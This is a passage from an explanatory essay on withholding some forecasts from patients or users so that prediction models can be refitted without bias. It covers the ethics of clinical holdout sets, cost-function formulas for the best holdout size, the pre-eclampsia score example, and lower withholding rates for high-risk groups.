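| Heart-tracing alert, high-risk patients | Death from heart disease | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.2 |

Taken at face value, these results imply that withholding 1,000 warnings would lead to four more deaths with CONCERN and 22 more with the heart-tracing alert, while withholding 1,000 kidney alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals would lead to 70 fewer. Nobody could have predicted this ranking from the accuracy of the warnings. A service also can't safely take its h from a trial elsewhere, because identical kidney alerts produced such different results within one health system.

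### A forecast that helped some farmers and not others

Outside medicine, the harm of going without a forecast is often measured in units other than deaths. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, sampled five farmers in each of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana and randomly assigned the villages to a monsoon forecast, an insurance offer or neither. The forecast gave the monsoon's arrival date about 40 days ahead. For Telangana, it had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years.

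Farmers' expectations in the forecast villages ended up 26% closer to the true date. Their food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the villages with neither, and a broader index of welfare was 0.06 standard deviations higher. Both of these results only just reach statistical significance.

Farmers' responses depended on what they had expected. That year's forecast was for an average monsoon. Farmers who had feared a late one learned that the season would be better than they had thought and increased their investment by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who had hoped for an early one may have cut back slightly. Those who had expected an average one changed nothing, so the forecast was probably worth little to them, however accurate it was. In a year with an unusual monsoon, more farmers would have had wrong expectations, and going without the forecast would presumably have done more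 harm.

An average h can therefore hide large differences between people and between years. This is one reason to consider withholding forecasts less often from the people whom a missing warning would harm most.

### What is owed to the person who goes without

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine holdout sets against the standard principles of medical ethics. They reject the method for some uses, even though two of them, Aslett and Liley, helped develop it.

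Chislett and colleagues begin from a conflict within beneficence, the duty to do good. A doctor who has an accurate score should use it for the patient in the room. But if every doctor does so, the records stop showing the untreated risk and the next score is worse for everybody. Doing good for the whole population therefore favours a random holdout, in which some patients go without a score. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, leads to the same conflict, because a score that understates the danger to high-risk patients also harms them. Chislett and colleagues add, however, that if going without a score could directly harm someone, a holdout may be wrong even when that person has volunteered.

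Their view on autonomy is milder. Patients in the holdout set can still have or refuse any treatment available to other patients. But they lose information that might have affected their choice, and normally they don't know it. Withholding the score is also a problem for truth-telling, because a patient who knew that a score was possible would reasonably expect to get one, and the doctor doesn't mention it. A public notice that the clinic withholds a small share of scores at random would partly answer this objection without affecting which patients are selected, but it wouldn't give them a choice.

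Justice is mainly a question of how to draw the sample. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways:

- **Simple random sampling** favours no group and gives the least biased data. Two patients of the same doctor may get different care, though, and neither has agreed to it.
- **Cluster sampling** withholds scores from whole clinics or regions. Everybody in a clinic gets the same care, and the doctor can use all the information available there. The cost is a "postcode lottery" between places, and a few clinics may not represent the population.
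- **Volunteer sampling** respects autonomy best, but volunteers differ from other people, so the next score is biased for everyone else. The burden also falls on whichever groups volunteer most. Patients may feel pressed to take part by their doctors, or by the knowledge that their own group would otherwise be missing from the data.

They lean towards cluster sampling as an ethical safeguard, provided that the clusters are well chosen, but leave open the comparison of sample sizes, which also matters ethically. In the earlier example of withholding forecasts from whole clinics, matching 1,000 independent cases takes about 3,000 people. If h is 0.6 percentage points, that means about 18 extra events instead of 6, so treating everyone in a clinic equally would triple the total harm.

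### An admission score and a sepsis alarm

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can look up the score, which is recalculated monthly, but it prescribes no particular action and is only one of many things they consider. A patient without a score would probably suffer little harm, and not immediately.

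The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes and sends automatic alarms. Treatment may follow an alarm within minutes and save the patient's life. The patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. Chislett and colleagues call a holdout in this setting, with or without consent, a "gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

The contrast is sensible, but the second verdict depends on the alarm working. SCREEN hid sepsis alerts for more than 30,000 admissions, and the raw death rate was no higher among them. The trial doesn't refute the verdict, because its alerts came from a much simpler rule, on general wards, and the hospitals hid them before anyone had shown that they helped. It does suggest that condemning a holdout requires evidence that the alarm changes what happens to patients, as well as a serious disease.

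Chislett and colleagues also observe that the more dangerous it is to go without a score, the more dangerous it generally is to have a wrong one. The arguments for and against a holdout therefore tend to strengthen together, which complicates any simple rule.

### Does refusing a holdout do more harm?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that in many circumstances it would be unethical not to use a holdout set. A holdout limits the harm to the people in it, whereas the alternatives introduce errors into everyone else's scores. They prove a version of this for large populations. If the size of the holdout grows with the square root of the population, total harm comes close to what it would be if the no-forecast risk could be observed without withholding any forecasts. Total harm remains higher by a substantial factor if the score is never updated or is refitted to ordinary records.

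Simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. At a withholding rate of 1%, the hypothetical service withholds forecasts from 1,000 people, which causes about 6 extra events a year among them. Its forecasts prevent about 594 events a year among the other 99,000. The holdout prevents more events than it causes if it preserves a little over 1% of that benefit.

But the argument depends on several conditions, one of which is that the no-forecast risk drifts. If that risk doesn't change, the original score stays correct, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that keeping it is then better than a holdout.

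Another assumption is that people respond to the score and that their response improves outcomes. If nobody responds, ordinary records are undistorted, and if people respond but it doesn't help, there is no benefit to preserve. The proof assumes that a perfect score would lower the average risk, and that the benefit falls short of the maximum only in proportion to the score's squared error. The kidney alert doesn't fit this assumption well, since it was right more than 99% of the time but had no measurable preventive effect. The assumption may well hold for the pre-eclampsia score, where the forecast leads to a specific treatment that works, but somebody has to test it for each new system.

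The harm to each person must also be finite. If it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, no benefit elsewhere can compensate, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that people must then accept a worse score. At the other extreme, they mention tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections, where existing practice often finds the cases anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the holdout is large enough to produce a better score. A holdout of 1,000 people with 20 events may not be. If the refitted score is no better than the old one, the six extra events brought no benefit, so a holdout that is too small can be harder to justify than a larger one.

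Even if all this holds, the total doesn't show who bears the harm. Doctors generally decide on aspirin once per pregnancy, so a woman whose score is withheld this year gets no benefit from next year's better score. Her chance of getting a good score depended on earlier patients whose scores were withheld. This kind of reciprocity between successive groups of patients seems fair if everyone faces the same small chance of having their score withheld. It is a weaker defence for the first group, who gain nothing from an earlier holdout, and for anyone whose h is far above the average.

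### When the forecast is known to work

Researchers usually justify randomising patients by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better, but this justification fails for an established forecast. Either trials have shown that the forecast helps, so withholding it is known to be worse for the patient, or it doesn't help and there is no reason to maintain it. Chislett and colleagues conclude that equipoise can hold only when a forecast is first deployed, before anyone has established whether it is effective.

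They reply that a holdout is meant to maintain a system that would otherwise decay, whereas a trial is run to gain knowledge against a steady background of existing care. That explains why a health service might want a holdout, but it doesn't give the individual patient a reason to accept one, and the ethical case for a holdout is still weakest where the forecast is best.

The service can reduce the conflict in practice by withholding forecasts most often at the start, when nobody yet knows whether they help. The same cases then serve both as a trial of the forecast and as training data for its successor. The kidney trial shows the risk of skipping this step, because health systems in the US and Britain had already introduced such alerts widely on the assumption that they helped.

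Also, evidence of benefit goes out of date along with the score. In the model of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the harm of withholding the score now in use works out as

h = k₁ − k₂ξ²

where k₁ is the reduction in average risk that a perfect score would bring, ξ² is the mean squared error of the actual score, and k₂ converts that error into lost benefit. As the score drifts away from the truth, h shrinks, and for a bad enough score it becomes negative. A patient loses less by missing a stale score than a fresh one. Their practice of taking withheld cases shortly before the next refit therefore also places the withholding at the time when it should do least harm. After enough drift, experts may again be honestly unsure whether the old score helps.

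### Consent and review

US rules let an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, waive the requirement for consent. In *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021), Wilson set out the three main conditions for the kidney trial: the intervention must not infringe the patient's rights or welfare, the study must be infeasible if consent is required, and the risk must be no more than minimal. The trial easily met the second condition, because asking for consent would have meant telling patients that they had kidney injury, and they could then have told their doctors. The board accepted that an alert that only displayed existing information posed minimal risk. After the results, Wilson and colleagues wrote that for this alert the assumption had "proved incorrect".

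For a holdout on a working forecast, the board must judge whether withholding the forecast, rather than issuing it, is minimal risk. This becomes harder to affirm with each trial that shows a benefit. Going without a system as effective as CONCERN appears to be adds roughly a 1 in 250 chance of dying, which is difficult to call minimal. The minimal-risk condition looks achievable for a score like SPARRA.

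Chislett and colleagues say that the law in Britain does not necessarily require consent for using health records to train a prediction model, although patients can opt out of having their data used for research. A doctor doesn't need consent to consult a score either. But they think withholding a score for the sake of future patients may ethically require consent. They also think asking for it would very likely bias the sample and might be impractical in the National Health Service. They leave each setting to weigh these concerns, and warn that holdouts without consent could damage trust in the health system.

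A service might avoid some of this scrutiny by describing its holdout as maintenance. According to the BMJ article, a hospital can switch on an alert with no real oversight but may struggle to get approval to study one. In *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*, Wilson says that what hospitals now consider "quality improvement" deserves closer evaluation. The same should apply to holdouts, because what a hospital calls the procedure doesn't change the patient's risk.

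### Monitoring and stopping

The kidney trial had serious safeguards. An outside data and safety monitoring board assessed it four times, once in a formal interim analysis halfway through recruitment. The guidelines recommended stopping for benefit if the P value was 0.001 or below, and for harm if it was 0.005 or below. Any hospital could also stop on its own authority.

The trial's monitoring missed the problem at the two non-teaching hospitals. They joined after the interim analysis, and the board's analyses did not separate the hospitals. At the end of the trial, the difference in deaths there had a P value of 0.003, which would have met the threshold for harm, while the difference in the trial's main outcome, at 0.006, would have narrowly missed it. Checking every hospital and outcome separately would produce more false alarms, so a board has to decide beforehand which comparisons it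 will watch. After the results came in, staff reviewed every study death at the two hospitals and found no common cause, so reviewing individual cases during the trial would probably not have revealed the problem either.

A holdout on a forecast that works needs a different stopping rule from a trial. A trial stops when one group is clearly doing worse. If a service applied that rule to its holdout, it would eventually have to stop just because the data confirmed that forecasts help. A better rule is to set a ceiling on h in advance and stop withholding forecasts if the evidence puts h above it. If the people without forecasts do better, the service should stop issuing the forecasts.

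Small holdouts are also hard to monitor. Suppose the invented service withholds 1% of its forecasts and its board uses the kidney trial's threshold for harm. For the data to have an 80% chance of crossing that threshold within a year, h would have to be around two percentage points, roughly three times the assumed value. By then the 1,000 people in the holdout set would have suffered about 20 extra events. The board therefore cannot rely on the holdout's data for early warning of harm. It needs a good estimate of h from a larger trial before the service starts withholding at a low rate, and a new estimate when the treatment or the forecast changes.

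## Choosing how often to withhold

A service that has estimated its excess harm can work out how many forecasts to withhold. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the trade-off between harm to people whose forecasts are withheld and better forecasts for everyone else as a cost function, and look for its minimum.

### The cost function

Suppose N people are due a forecast in each period and the service withholds n of those forecasts. Then:

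total cost = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average loss for a person who gets no forecast, and k₂(n) is the average loss for a person whose forecast comes from a model fitted to n withheld cases. The loss can be the number of bad outcomes, or it can include the expense of treatment. Each additional withheld forecast increases the first term but reduces the second, mainly because a model with more training cases gives better forecasts. The formula assumes that the period in which forecasts are withheld has as many people as the next period, when people benefit from the model.

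We measure both k₁ and k₂(n) relative to the risk under a perfect forecast. Subtracting this baseline lowers the total by the same amount for every n, so the best n doesn't change. k₁ is then the reduction in risk that a perfect forecast would bring, as in the earlier formula for h, and k₂(n) is the part of that reduction lost because the model is imperfect.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total has a single lowest point under four conditions. First, the care of people without forecasts does not depend on how many of them there are. Second, more training cases always make the forecast more useful. Third, each extra case helps less than the one before. Fourth, a model fitted to very few cases does worse than no forecast, while a model fitted to enough cases does better.

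At the lowest point, withholding one more forecast does as much harm as good:

k₁ − k₂(n) = −k₂′(n) · (N − n)

The left side is the harm to the next person whose forecast is withheld. On the right, −k₂′(n) is how much one more training case improves each forecast, and N − n is the number of people who get that improvement. When few cases have been withheld, the right side is larger, so the service should withhold more. As n grows, the left side rises towards the full benefit of a perfect forecast and the right side falls to zero, so the two sides must meet. They always meet above the break-even size, the number of training cases at which the forecast is only as good as no forecast.

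### Why the best number grows with the square root of the population

For many simple models, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. If the excess cost per forecast falls in the same way, k₂(n) = c/n for some constant c, and

total cost = k₁n + cN/n − c

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

n* = √(cN / k₁)

A population four times as large therefore needs only twice as many withheld cases, so the best withholding rate is half as high. More cases should be withheld if the model learns more slowly. If the excess cost falls as 1/nᵇ, the best number grows roughly as N^(1/(1 + b)), which is N^(2/3) when b is one half.

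The square root also appears in the design of clinical trials, the closest precedent Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues could find. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, chose a trial's size by considering the population its result would serve, and the best size grew with the square root of that population. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* found the same growth in its own model, except when fewer than about 3,000 people would benefit. In that case, the regulator did better to skip the trial and decide on existing beliefs.

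### The best rate for the invented service

The invented service makes 100,000 forecasts a year. If a perfect forecast would lower the average risk by 0.6 percentage points (k₁ = 0.006), and a model fitted to n withheld cases falls short of this by 2/n, then with 1,000 cases the shortfall is 0.2 points, a third of the possible benefit. The break-even size is 333 cases. The best number to withhold is √(2 × 100,000 / 0.006), or about 5,800 a year.

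| Forecasts withheld per year | Rate | Excess bad outcomes among withheld people | Excess among exposed people | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 0.3% | 2 | 598 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6 | 198 | 204 |
| 2,900 | 2.9% | 17 | 67 | 84 |
| 5,800 | 5.8% | 35 | 32 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| 11,500 | 11.5% | 69 | 15 | 84 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 120 | 8 | 128 |

Withholding 1% of forecasts causes three times as much harm as the best rate, because nearly everyone else then gets a poor forecast. This harm is easy to overlook because only six of the excess outcomes occur among the people whose forecasts are withheld. Withholding 10% causes only 11 more excess outcomes than the best rate.

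The total changes little near its lowest point. Withholding half or twice the best number adds about 17 bad outcomes a year, and withholding two-thirds or one and a half times the best number adds about six. A service can therefore choose a reasonable rate with only a rough idea of k₁ and c, especially as both enter the formula under a square root. For example, if the excess harm were four times as large as expected, the best number would halve.

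Withholding too many or too few by the same factor raises the total by about the same amount, but missing by the same number does not. Withholding 4,000 too few would raise the total to about 120, while withholding 4,000 too many would raise it to 77. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise erring on the high side. Increasing n adds at most k₁ to the total per extra case, whereas reducing n can add much more per case.

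This advice gives every bad outcome equal weight, whoever suffers it. At the best rate, each withheld person bears an added risk of 0.6 points, compared with about 0.03 points for each exposed person. Harm to withheld people might be counted double by somebody who thinks that deliberately withholding a warning is worse than issuing a slightly inaccurate one. The best number to withhold then falls to about 4,100, and total harm, counted without the doubling, rises only from 67 to about 71. Because the curve is flat, withholding somewhat less often for ethical reasons adds little harm, but this doesn't justify a rate of 1%.

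With a million forecasts a year, the best number to withhold is about 18,300, or 1.8%, and the excess comes to about 217 bad outcomes. That is about three times the harm for ten times as many forecasts. Smaller services have to withhold a much larger share. A service with 10,000 forecasts a year should withhold 18% of them, and for one with 333 or fewer the formula gives a rate of 100%, which would mean not running the service. Several small clinics would do better to share one model and one holdout set, if their patients are similar. These figures assume a single withholding rate for everyone, but a service can set lower rates for people whom a missing warning would harm most.

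### Withholding first, and then again

If the no-forecast risk never changed, the best time to withhold forecasts would be at the very start. A withheld case does the same harm whenever it occurs, but the earlier it occurs, the more forecasts it improves. Suppose the invented service will run for ten years with no drift. It should treat its million forecasts as one population and withhold about the first 18,300 and no others, which means collecting data for 67 days before launch. If the risk varies with the season, though, 67 days in winter would be a poor sample. The excess over ten years would be about 217 bad outcomes, compared with about 670 if the service started a new holdout set every year.

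Online businesses do much the same when they show two versions of a page to a test group and then give everyone the better one. *Test & Roll* (2018) derives the most profitable size for the test group and finds that it also grows with the square root of the number of customers. If the better version stays the same over time, this design earns nearly as much as Thompson sampling, which keeps adjusting how many people see each version as results come in.

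If there is drift, the service has to withhold forecasts again, but it doesn't have to do so every year. It can keep using the old forecast instead. For the invented service, a year's holdout would allow 67 of the 600 bad outcomes that perfect forecasts could prevent, so renewing the forecast is worthwhile only if keeping the old one would lose more than about 11% of that possible benefit over the coming year.

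The speed of drift therefore determines how often to refit, which in turn affects how often to withhold. Suppose the excess cost of each forecast rises by a fixed amount for every year since the last refit. If that amount is 0.02 points, the invented service should refit about every 2.3 years and withhold 3.8% of all forecasts. If it is 0.1 points, the service should refit about every nine months and withhold 6.5%.

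The timing of withholding within each interval also matters. If the invented service spreads its 5,800 withheld cases over the whole year, they are on average six months old at the refit and a year old halfway through the next forecast's period of use. If it takes them all from the last quarter, these ages fall to six weeks and seven and a half months, but it must withhold 23% of that quarter's forecasts. Only people due a forecast in those months then risk having it withheld, and the sample covers only one season. If outcomes take months to arrive, the withholding must also end that many months before the refit.

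### How the harm grows with the population

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove general results about how total harm grows with N. If the service can refit as often as it likes, a holdout keeps the growth to order N^(2/3) at most. The reason is visible in the invented example. For refits every δ years, the yearly harm is roughly

2√(k₁cN / δ) + qNδ/2

where q is the yearly rise in each forecast's excess cost. The first part comes from withholding forecasts and from learning on limited data, and frequent refits make it larger. The second comes from using forecasts that have gone out of date, and frequent refits make it smaller. The sum is lowest when δ shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), and both parts then grow as N^(2/3). A service with 1,000 times as many people would refit ten times as often, with ten times as many withheld cases at each refit. Its total harm would be 100 times as large,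 so the harm per person would be a tenth of what it was.

If the interval is fixed, the harm from outdated forecasts grows in proportion to N, even for a service that could observe the no-forecast risk without withholding any forecasts. The holdout comes so close to this ideal in the theorem mentioned earlier because both share that harm. The paper's main text states the theorem for a holdout that grows as N^(1/2), and the supplement states it for N^(2/3). The proof works for either because it requires only that the holdout keep growing while its share of the population shrinks toward zero. The square root therefore comes from the cost function, not from this theorem.

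Never refitting the forecast, or refitting it to ordinary records, leads to harm that grows at least in proportion to N. Never refitting has this effect because drift leaves the old forecast wrong by some amount for each person, however many people there are.

The more interesting argument concerns refitting to ordinary records over two consecutive periods. An inaccurate forecast harms people in the first period, while an accurate one distorts the records, so the refitted forecast is wrong in the second. Some harm is therefore unavoidable, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The argument doesn't depend on drift, so a service that refits to ordinary records just to adopt a better algorithm does the same damage. However, the guaranteed minimum harm depends on the square of k₁, so the theorem guarantees only a small loss where forecasts bring little benefit.

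Besides their assumptions about how forecasts help people, the theorems assume that drift is gradual and that the model can approach the true risk as its training data grow. After a sudden change, every existing forecast is wrong, and a holdout can only help to rebuild the model. If the model has the wrong form, its error levels off above zero, and harm under the holdout grows in proportion to N as well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect the holdout to still do better than the alternatives in that case, but they don't prove it.

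They relax the strict link between squared error and harm. If small errors do more harm than that link implies, so that harm can be as large as the squared error raised to a power b below one, the growth rate becomes N^(2/(2+b)). For b = 1/2, the rate is N^0.8.

These statements are about very large populations, so a service with 100,000 forecasts a year can't rely on them to choose between a holdout and its old forecast. The 11% threshold is more useful for that decision.

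Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compared the strategies in a simulation with 200,000 people at each of 50 time points, refitting the model after every ten points. The true risk depended on 22 recorded characteristics, similar to those in the pre-eclampsia score, and on one that was unavailable to the model. The influence of these characteristics changed gradually. At each point the simulated doctors treated the 10% of people with the highest scores. The holdout strategies withheld the scores of half or all of the people at the last point before each refit.

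Harm grew as the score became outdated if it was never refitted, and rose sharply if it was refitted to ordinary records. The holdout strategies caused a brief spike in harm before each refit but kept it low otherwise. The simulation satisfies most of the theorems' assumptions by design, so it illustrates the theorems but doesn't test whether those assumptions hold in a real clinic.

### Estimating the learning curve

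To use the cost function, a service needs N, k₁ and the whole curve k₂(n). It usually knows N, and it can estimate k₁ from people who had no forecast, either before launch or in an earlier holdout set. The curve is harder to estimate because it describes models that nobody has used.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest fitting trial models to random subsets of the existing clean data, measuring how the error falls as the subsets grow, and converting error into harm. They argue that harm should be roughly a linear function of mean squared error, but the service still has to find the slope. It could ask experts, or it could measure the slope directly by giving some people forecasts from deliberately weaker models, an approach that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call ethically tenuous and expensive.

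Computing each point on the curve can take a long time, so it matters which sizes are tried. *OptHoldoutSize*, an R package by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, provides two algorithms for choosing them.

The parametric algorithm models the curve as a power law, k₂(n) = an⁻ᵇ + c, where c is now the cost that remains even with unlimited data. It fits a, b and c to a few points and computes the best n. It then adds a point at the n that should narrow the confidence interval most, refits the curve and repeats.

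The emulation algorithm starts from the same power law but allows the estimate to depart from it to fit the data. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown smooth curve and the uncertainty at every point. At each step it tries the size with the largest expected improvement on the lowest cost found so far, and stops when this expected improvement is too small to matter.

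When the true curve is a power law, the parametric algorithm is more precise than the emulator, but the emulator's extra variation adds little to the total, which is flat near its minimum. The parametric algorithm fails when the curve has another shape. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tested both on a curve with "double descent", in which the error falls, rises and falls again as the training data grow. The total then had two low points. The emulator found both, while the parametric algorithm gave a size between them, where the total was much higher. According to the package's guide *comparison of algorithms*, subtler mismatches also bias the result, for instance when the true curve decays exponentially.

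The emulator's estimates of the loss at each size are noisy, so it can stop too early at a size that looked good by chance. The paper's supplement adds a step that re-evaluates uncertain candidates before accepting an answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend the emulator for complex models and whenever the two algorithms disagree.

Neither algorithm is useful if it is unclear whether the forecasts help. When the data are compatible with k₁ being lower than the cost under the best possible model, the best n may not exist and its standard error is undefined. The service must therefore establish that its forecasts help before optimising the holdout.

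A more accurate type of model doesn't necessarily need fewer withheld cases. In a second simulation, with 5,000 people, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) led to lower costs than logistic regression at every holdout size when the true risk was complicated, but its best holdout size was larger. The best size depends on how much another case would improve the model, and the random forest, being more flexible, was presumably still improving at sizes where logistic regression had stopped.

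### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the method to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score. They imagined a region of five million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year, where the score is refitted every five years, so N is 400,000. They assumed that doctors always give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem at highest risk, and that aspirin lowers the risk by 63%. The score therefore changes only which women get aspirin.

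Without the score, doctors would use existing guidelines to choose whom to treat. Based on published data, the top tenth chosen this way includes about 20% of the women who would develop pre-eclampsia. The average risk after treatment is then 2.354%, which is k₁ in this application.

The parametric algorithm estimated the best holdout size as 12,684 pregnancies, or 3.2% of the total, with a 90% interval from 10,811 to 14,556. With a holdout of that size, the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years was 8,177, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score. Women with a score from the refitted model would have a risk of 2.034%. Going without the score would add 0.32 percentage points, or about 41 extra cases among the pregnancies in the holdout. The emulator's estimates were similar, at 13,313 pregnancies and 8,164 cases.

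The paper also correctly reports an overall risk of 2.044%, but it prints the calculation as 8,177 divided by five million, which is the population of the whole region. The divisor should be the 400,000 pregnancies.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *ASPRE example*, published the code with another run of the parametric algorithm. This run gave a best holdout of 10,271, with an interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The two answers differ by more than 2,000 pregnancies, but the fitted curve from the second run shows how little that matters:

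| Pregnancies withheld | Share of 400,000 | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 8,404 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 8,201 |
| 10,271 | 2.6% | 8,172 |
| 12,684 | 3.2% | 8,173 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 8,187 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 8,243 |

Any size from about 5,000 to 20,000 comes within about 15 cases of the minimum. The best size is far smaller than the roughly 59,000 pregnancies the original score was based on.

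The learning curve comes from synthetic data, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original records. They simulated women with similar characteristics and drew the outcomes from a rescaled version of the ASPRE score, which a logistic model could approximate almost perfectly. Such a model would probably fit real risks less well, in which case it would learn more slowly and the best holdout would be larger. The intervals around 12,684 and 10,271 don't account for this possibility.

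The calculation also assumes a fixed five-year interval and leaves out any harm from the score becoming outdated during those years. If drift is substantial, shortening the interval might prevent more cases than any change to the size of the holdout.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout of around 12,000 pregnancies late in the five-year period, in which doctors use their own judgement to decide on aspirin. If all 12,000 fell within one year, about 15% of that year's pregnancies would go without a score. Pre-eclampsia typically appears in the last third of pregnancy, months after the scan that produces the score, so the withholding would have to end roughly half a year before the refit.

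## Withholding less often where a warning matters more

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout for the pre-eclampsia score that withholds scores from all women at the same rate. But they estimate that existing guidelines identify a tenth of women whose untreated risk is 5.4%, compared with 2.4% for the rest. Chislett and colleagues observe that existing analysis of holdout sets is implicitly limited to simple random draws like this one. A service that can identify the people a missing warning would hurt most could withhold forecasts from them less often.

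Suppose the invented service's 100,000 people fall into two groups. The high-risk group, a tenth of the people, has a no-forecast risk of 11% and an excess harm of 5.1 percentage points. The other 90% have a risk of 1% and an excess harm of 0.1 points. The averages are still 2.0% and 0.6 points. If the service withholds 1% of the forecasts in each group, 100 high-risk people and 900 others receive no forecast. About five of the six extra events occur in the high-risk group.

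### The best rate for each group

Let group j contain a share Wⱼ of the N people, and let the service withhold each of their forecasts with probability εⱼ. A single outcome in the group has standard deviation Sⱼ = √(fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)). To estimate the average risk, the service takes the event rate among each group's withheld cases and averages these rates according to the groups' shares of the population. The variance of the result and the expected harm are

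Var(f̂) = (1/N) · Σ WⱼSⱼ² / εⱼ

H = N · Σ Wⱼhⱼεⱼ

A higher εⱼ reduces the variance and increases the harm. Per unit of added harm, the variance falls in proportion to Sⱼ² / (hⱼεⱼ²). If this were larger in one group than in another, the service could shift some withholding towards the first group and gain precision at no extra harm. At the best allocation it is therefore equal in all groups, which gives

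εⱼ ∝ Sⱼ / √hⱼ

Survey statisticians call this optimum allocation. Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977) proves it for surveys in which some units cost more to measure than others. Here, excess harm replaces the monetary cost. The rule minimizes variance for a fixed harm and also minimizes harm for a fixed variance.

In the example, S is 0.313 for the high-risk group and 0.099 for the rest. Dividing these by the square roots of 0.051 and 0.001 gives 1.39 and 3.15, so the service should withhold high-risk forecasts 0.44 times as often as the others. Every allocation in the table gives a standard error of 0.43 points for the average risk, the same as withholding 1% of forecasts uniformly.

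| High-risk rate relative to the rest | High-risk people withheld | Others withheld | Extra bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 6.0 |
| 0.44 | 73 | 1,500 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 2,800 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 5,100 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 53 | 47,500 | 50.2 |

The best allocation reduces the harm by only 13%, because the people harmed most by withholding also provide most of the information. If a missing forecast harmed everyone equally, forecasts should be withheld more often from the high-risk group than from the rest. Cochran illustrates the benefit of sampling a more variable group at a higher rate with 64 US cities, where the variance among the 16 largest is nearly ten times that among the other 48. A sample of 12 cities from each group estimated the total population of all 64 with a standard error of 1.04 million, compared with 1.37 million for a sample of 24 divided in proportion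 to the groups' sizes.

In the invented service, the high-risk group's variance is also nearly ten times as large, which alone would make the best withholding rate about three times as high. Its excess harm is 51 times as large, which alone would make the best rate one-seventh as high. These effects largely cancel. If outcomes in both groups varied equally, the best allocation would avoid 57% of the harm.

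For rare events, Sⱼ² is close to fⱼ, so the best rate depends mainly on hⱼ / fⱼ, the share of events that the forecast prevents. In the example, this share is 46% for the high-risk group and 10% for the rest. If the forecast prevented the same share of events in both groups, the best rates would be nearly equal, even if one group were in much more danger.

The table also shows that a service could easily overdo the protection. Compared with equal rates, withholding a fifth as often from high-risk people as from others prevents almost no extra harm, and withholding a tenth as often does more harm. To reach this precision, the service needs at least 52 high-risk cases, no matter how many other people it adds. Even the best allocation raises the standard error of the estimate for the high-risk group from 3.1 to 3.7 points.

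The formula also requires fⱼ, which the holdout is supposed to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) therefore treats allocation as a sequential problem, using each round's results to guide the next. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that sampling every group at the same rate gives the best error guarantee possible without assumptions about how much outcomes vary. Unequal rates offer a gain of at most 13%, so a service that is unsure of its inputs loses little by keeping equal rates.

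### Exempting the high-risk group

A service could also withhold no high-risk forecasts at all, which may be the only ethically acceptable choice where a missing warning could kill. If it still withholds 1% of forecasts from everyone else, the extra events fall by 85%, from 6.0 to 0.9 a year. But this also removes all direct evidence about the group that would suffer 55% of the events if nobody had a forecast.

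The service then has to extrapolate to the high-risk group from everyone else. Withheld cases just below the exemption threshold are informative about people just above it, but much less so about people far above it. Ordinary records can't replace the missing cases, because they show the high-risk group's risk with a forecast, 5.9%, which is little more than half its risk without one.

At first, even a rough extrapolation from low-risk cases could be as accurate as withholding some high-risk forecasts. Withholding 1% for a year yields 100 high-risk cases, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points around the true risk of 11%. A model that typically came within three points would do as well. Ten years of withholding would cut the standard error to about one point if the risk stayed the same, but more low-risk cases might never correct the extrapolation. Nobody could check the extrapolation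 against a holdout set of only low-risk cases, either. If the high-risk group's no-forecast risk rose to 15%, the average across all cases would rise from 2.0% to 2.4%, but the holdout set would look the same.

Tax audits provide some evidence of the bias that can result from never sampling one group. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly drawn tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past audits to test ways of combining the two. When an algorithm audited only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and a model predicted the rest, the estimates of average underpayment were substantially biased. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. The unaudited returns were the low-risk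 ones, whereas an exemption here would cover high-risk people, but in both cases the model has to predict for people unlike those it learned from. This favours withholding forecasts from the high-risk group at a low rate rather than never.

Exempting high-risk patients from withholding can also spoil the low-risk data. If doctors know about the exemption, they can infer from a missing score that the patient is not high-risk. That inference is itself a forecast, and they may act on it. They can also learn something from a missing score if the withholding rates are merely unequal, though much less. With equal rates, one in ten patients whose scores are withheld is high-risk, compared with about one in 21 under the best allocation.

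### Weighting each case by the inverse of its rate

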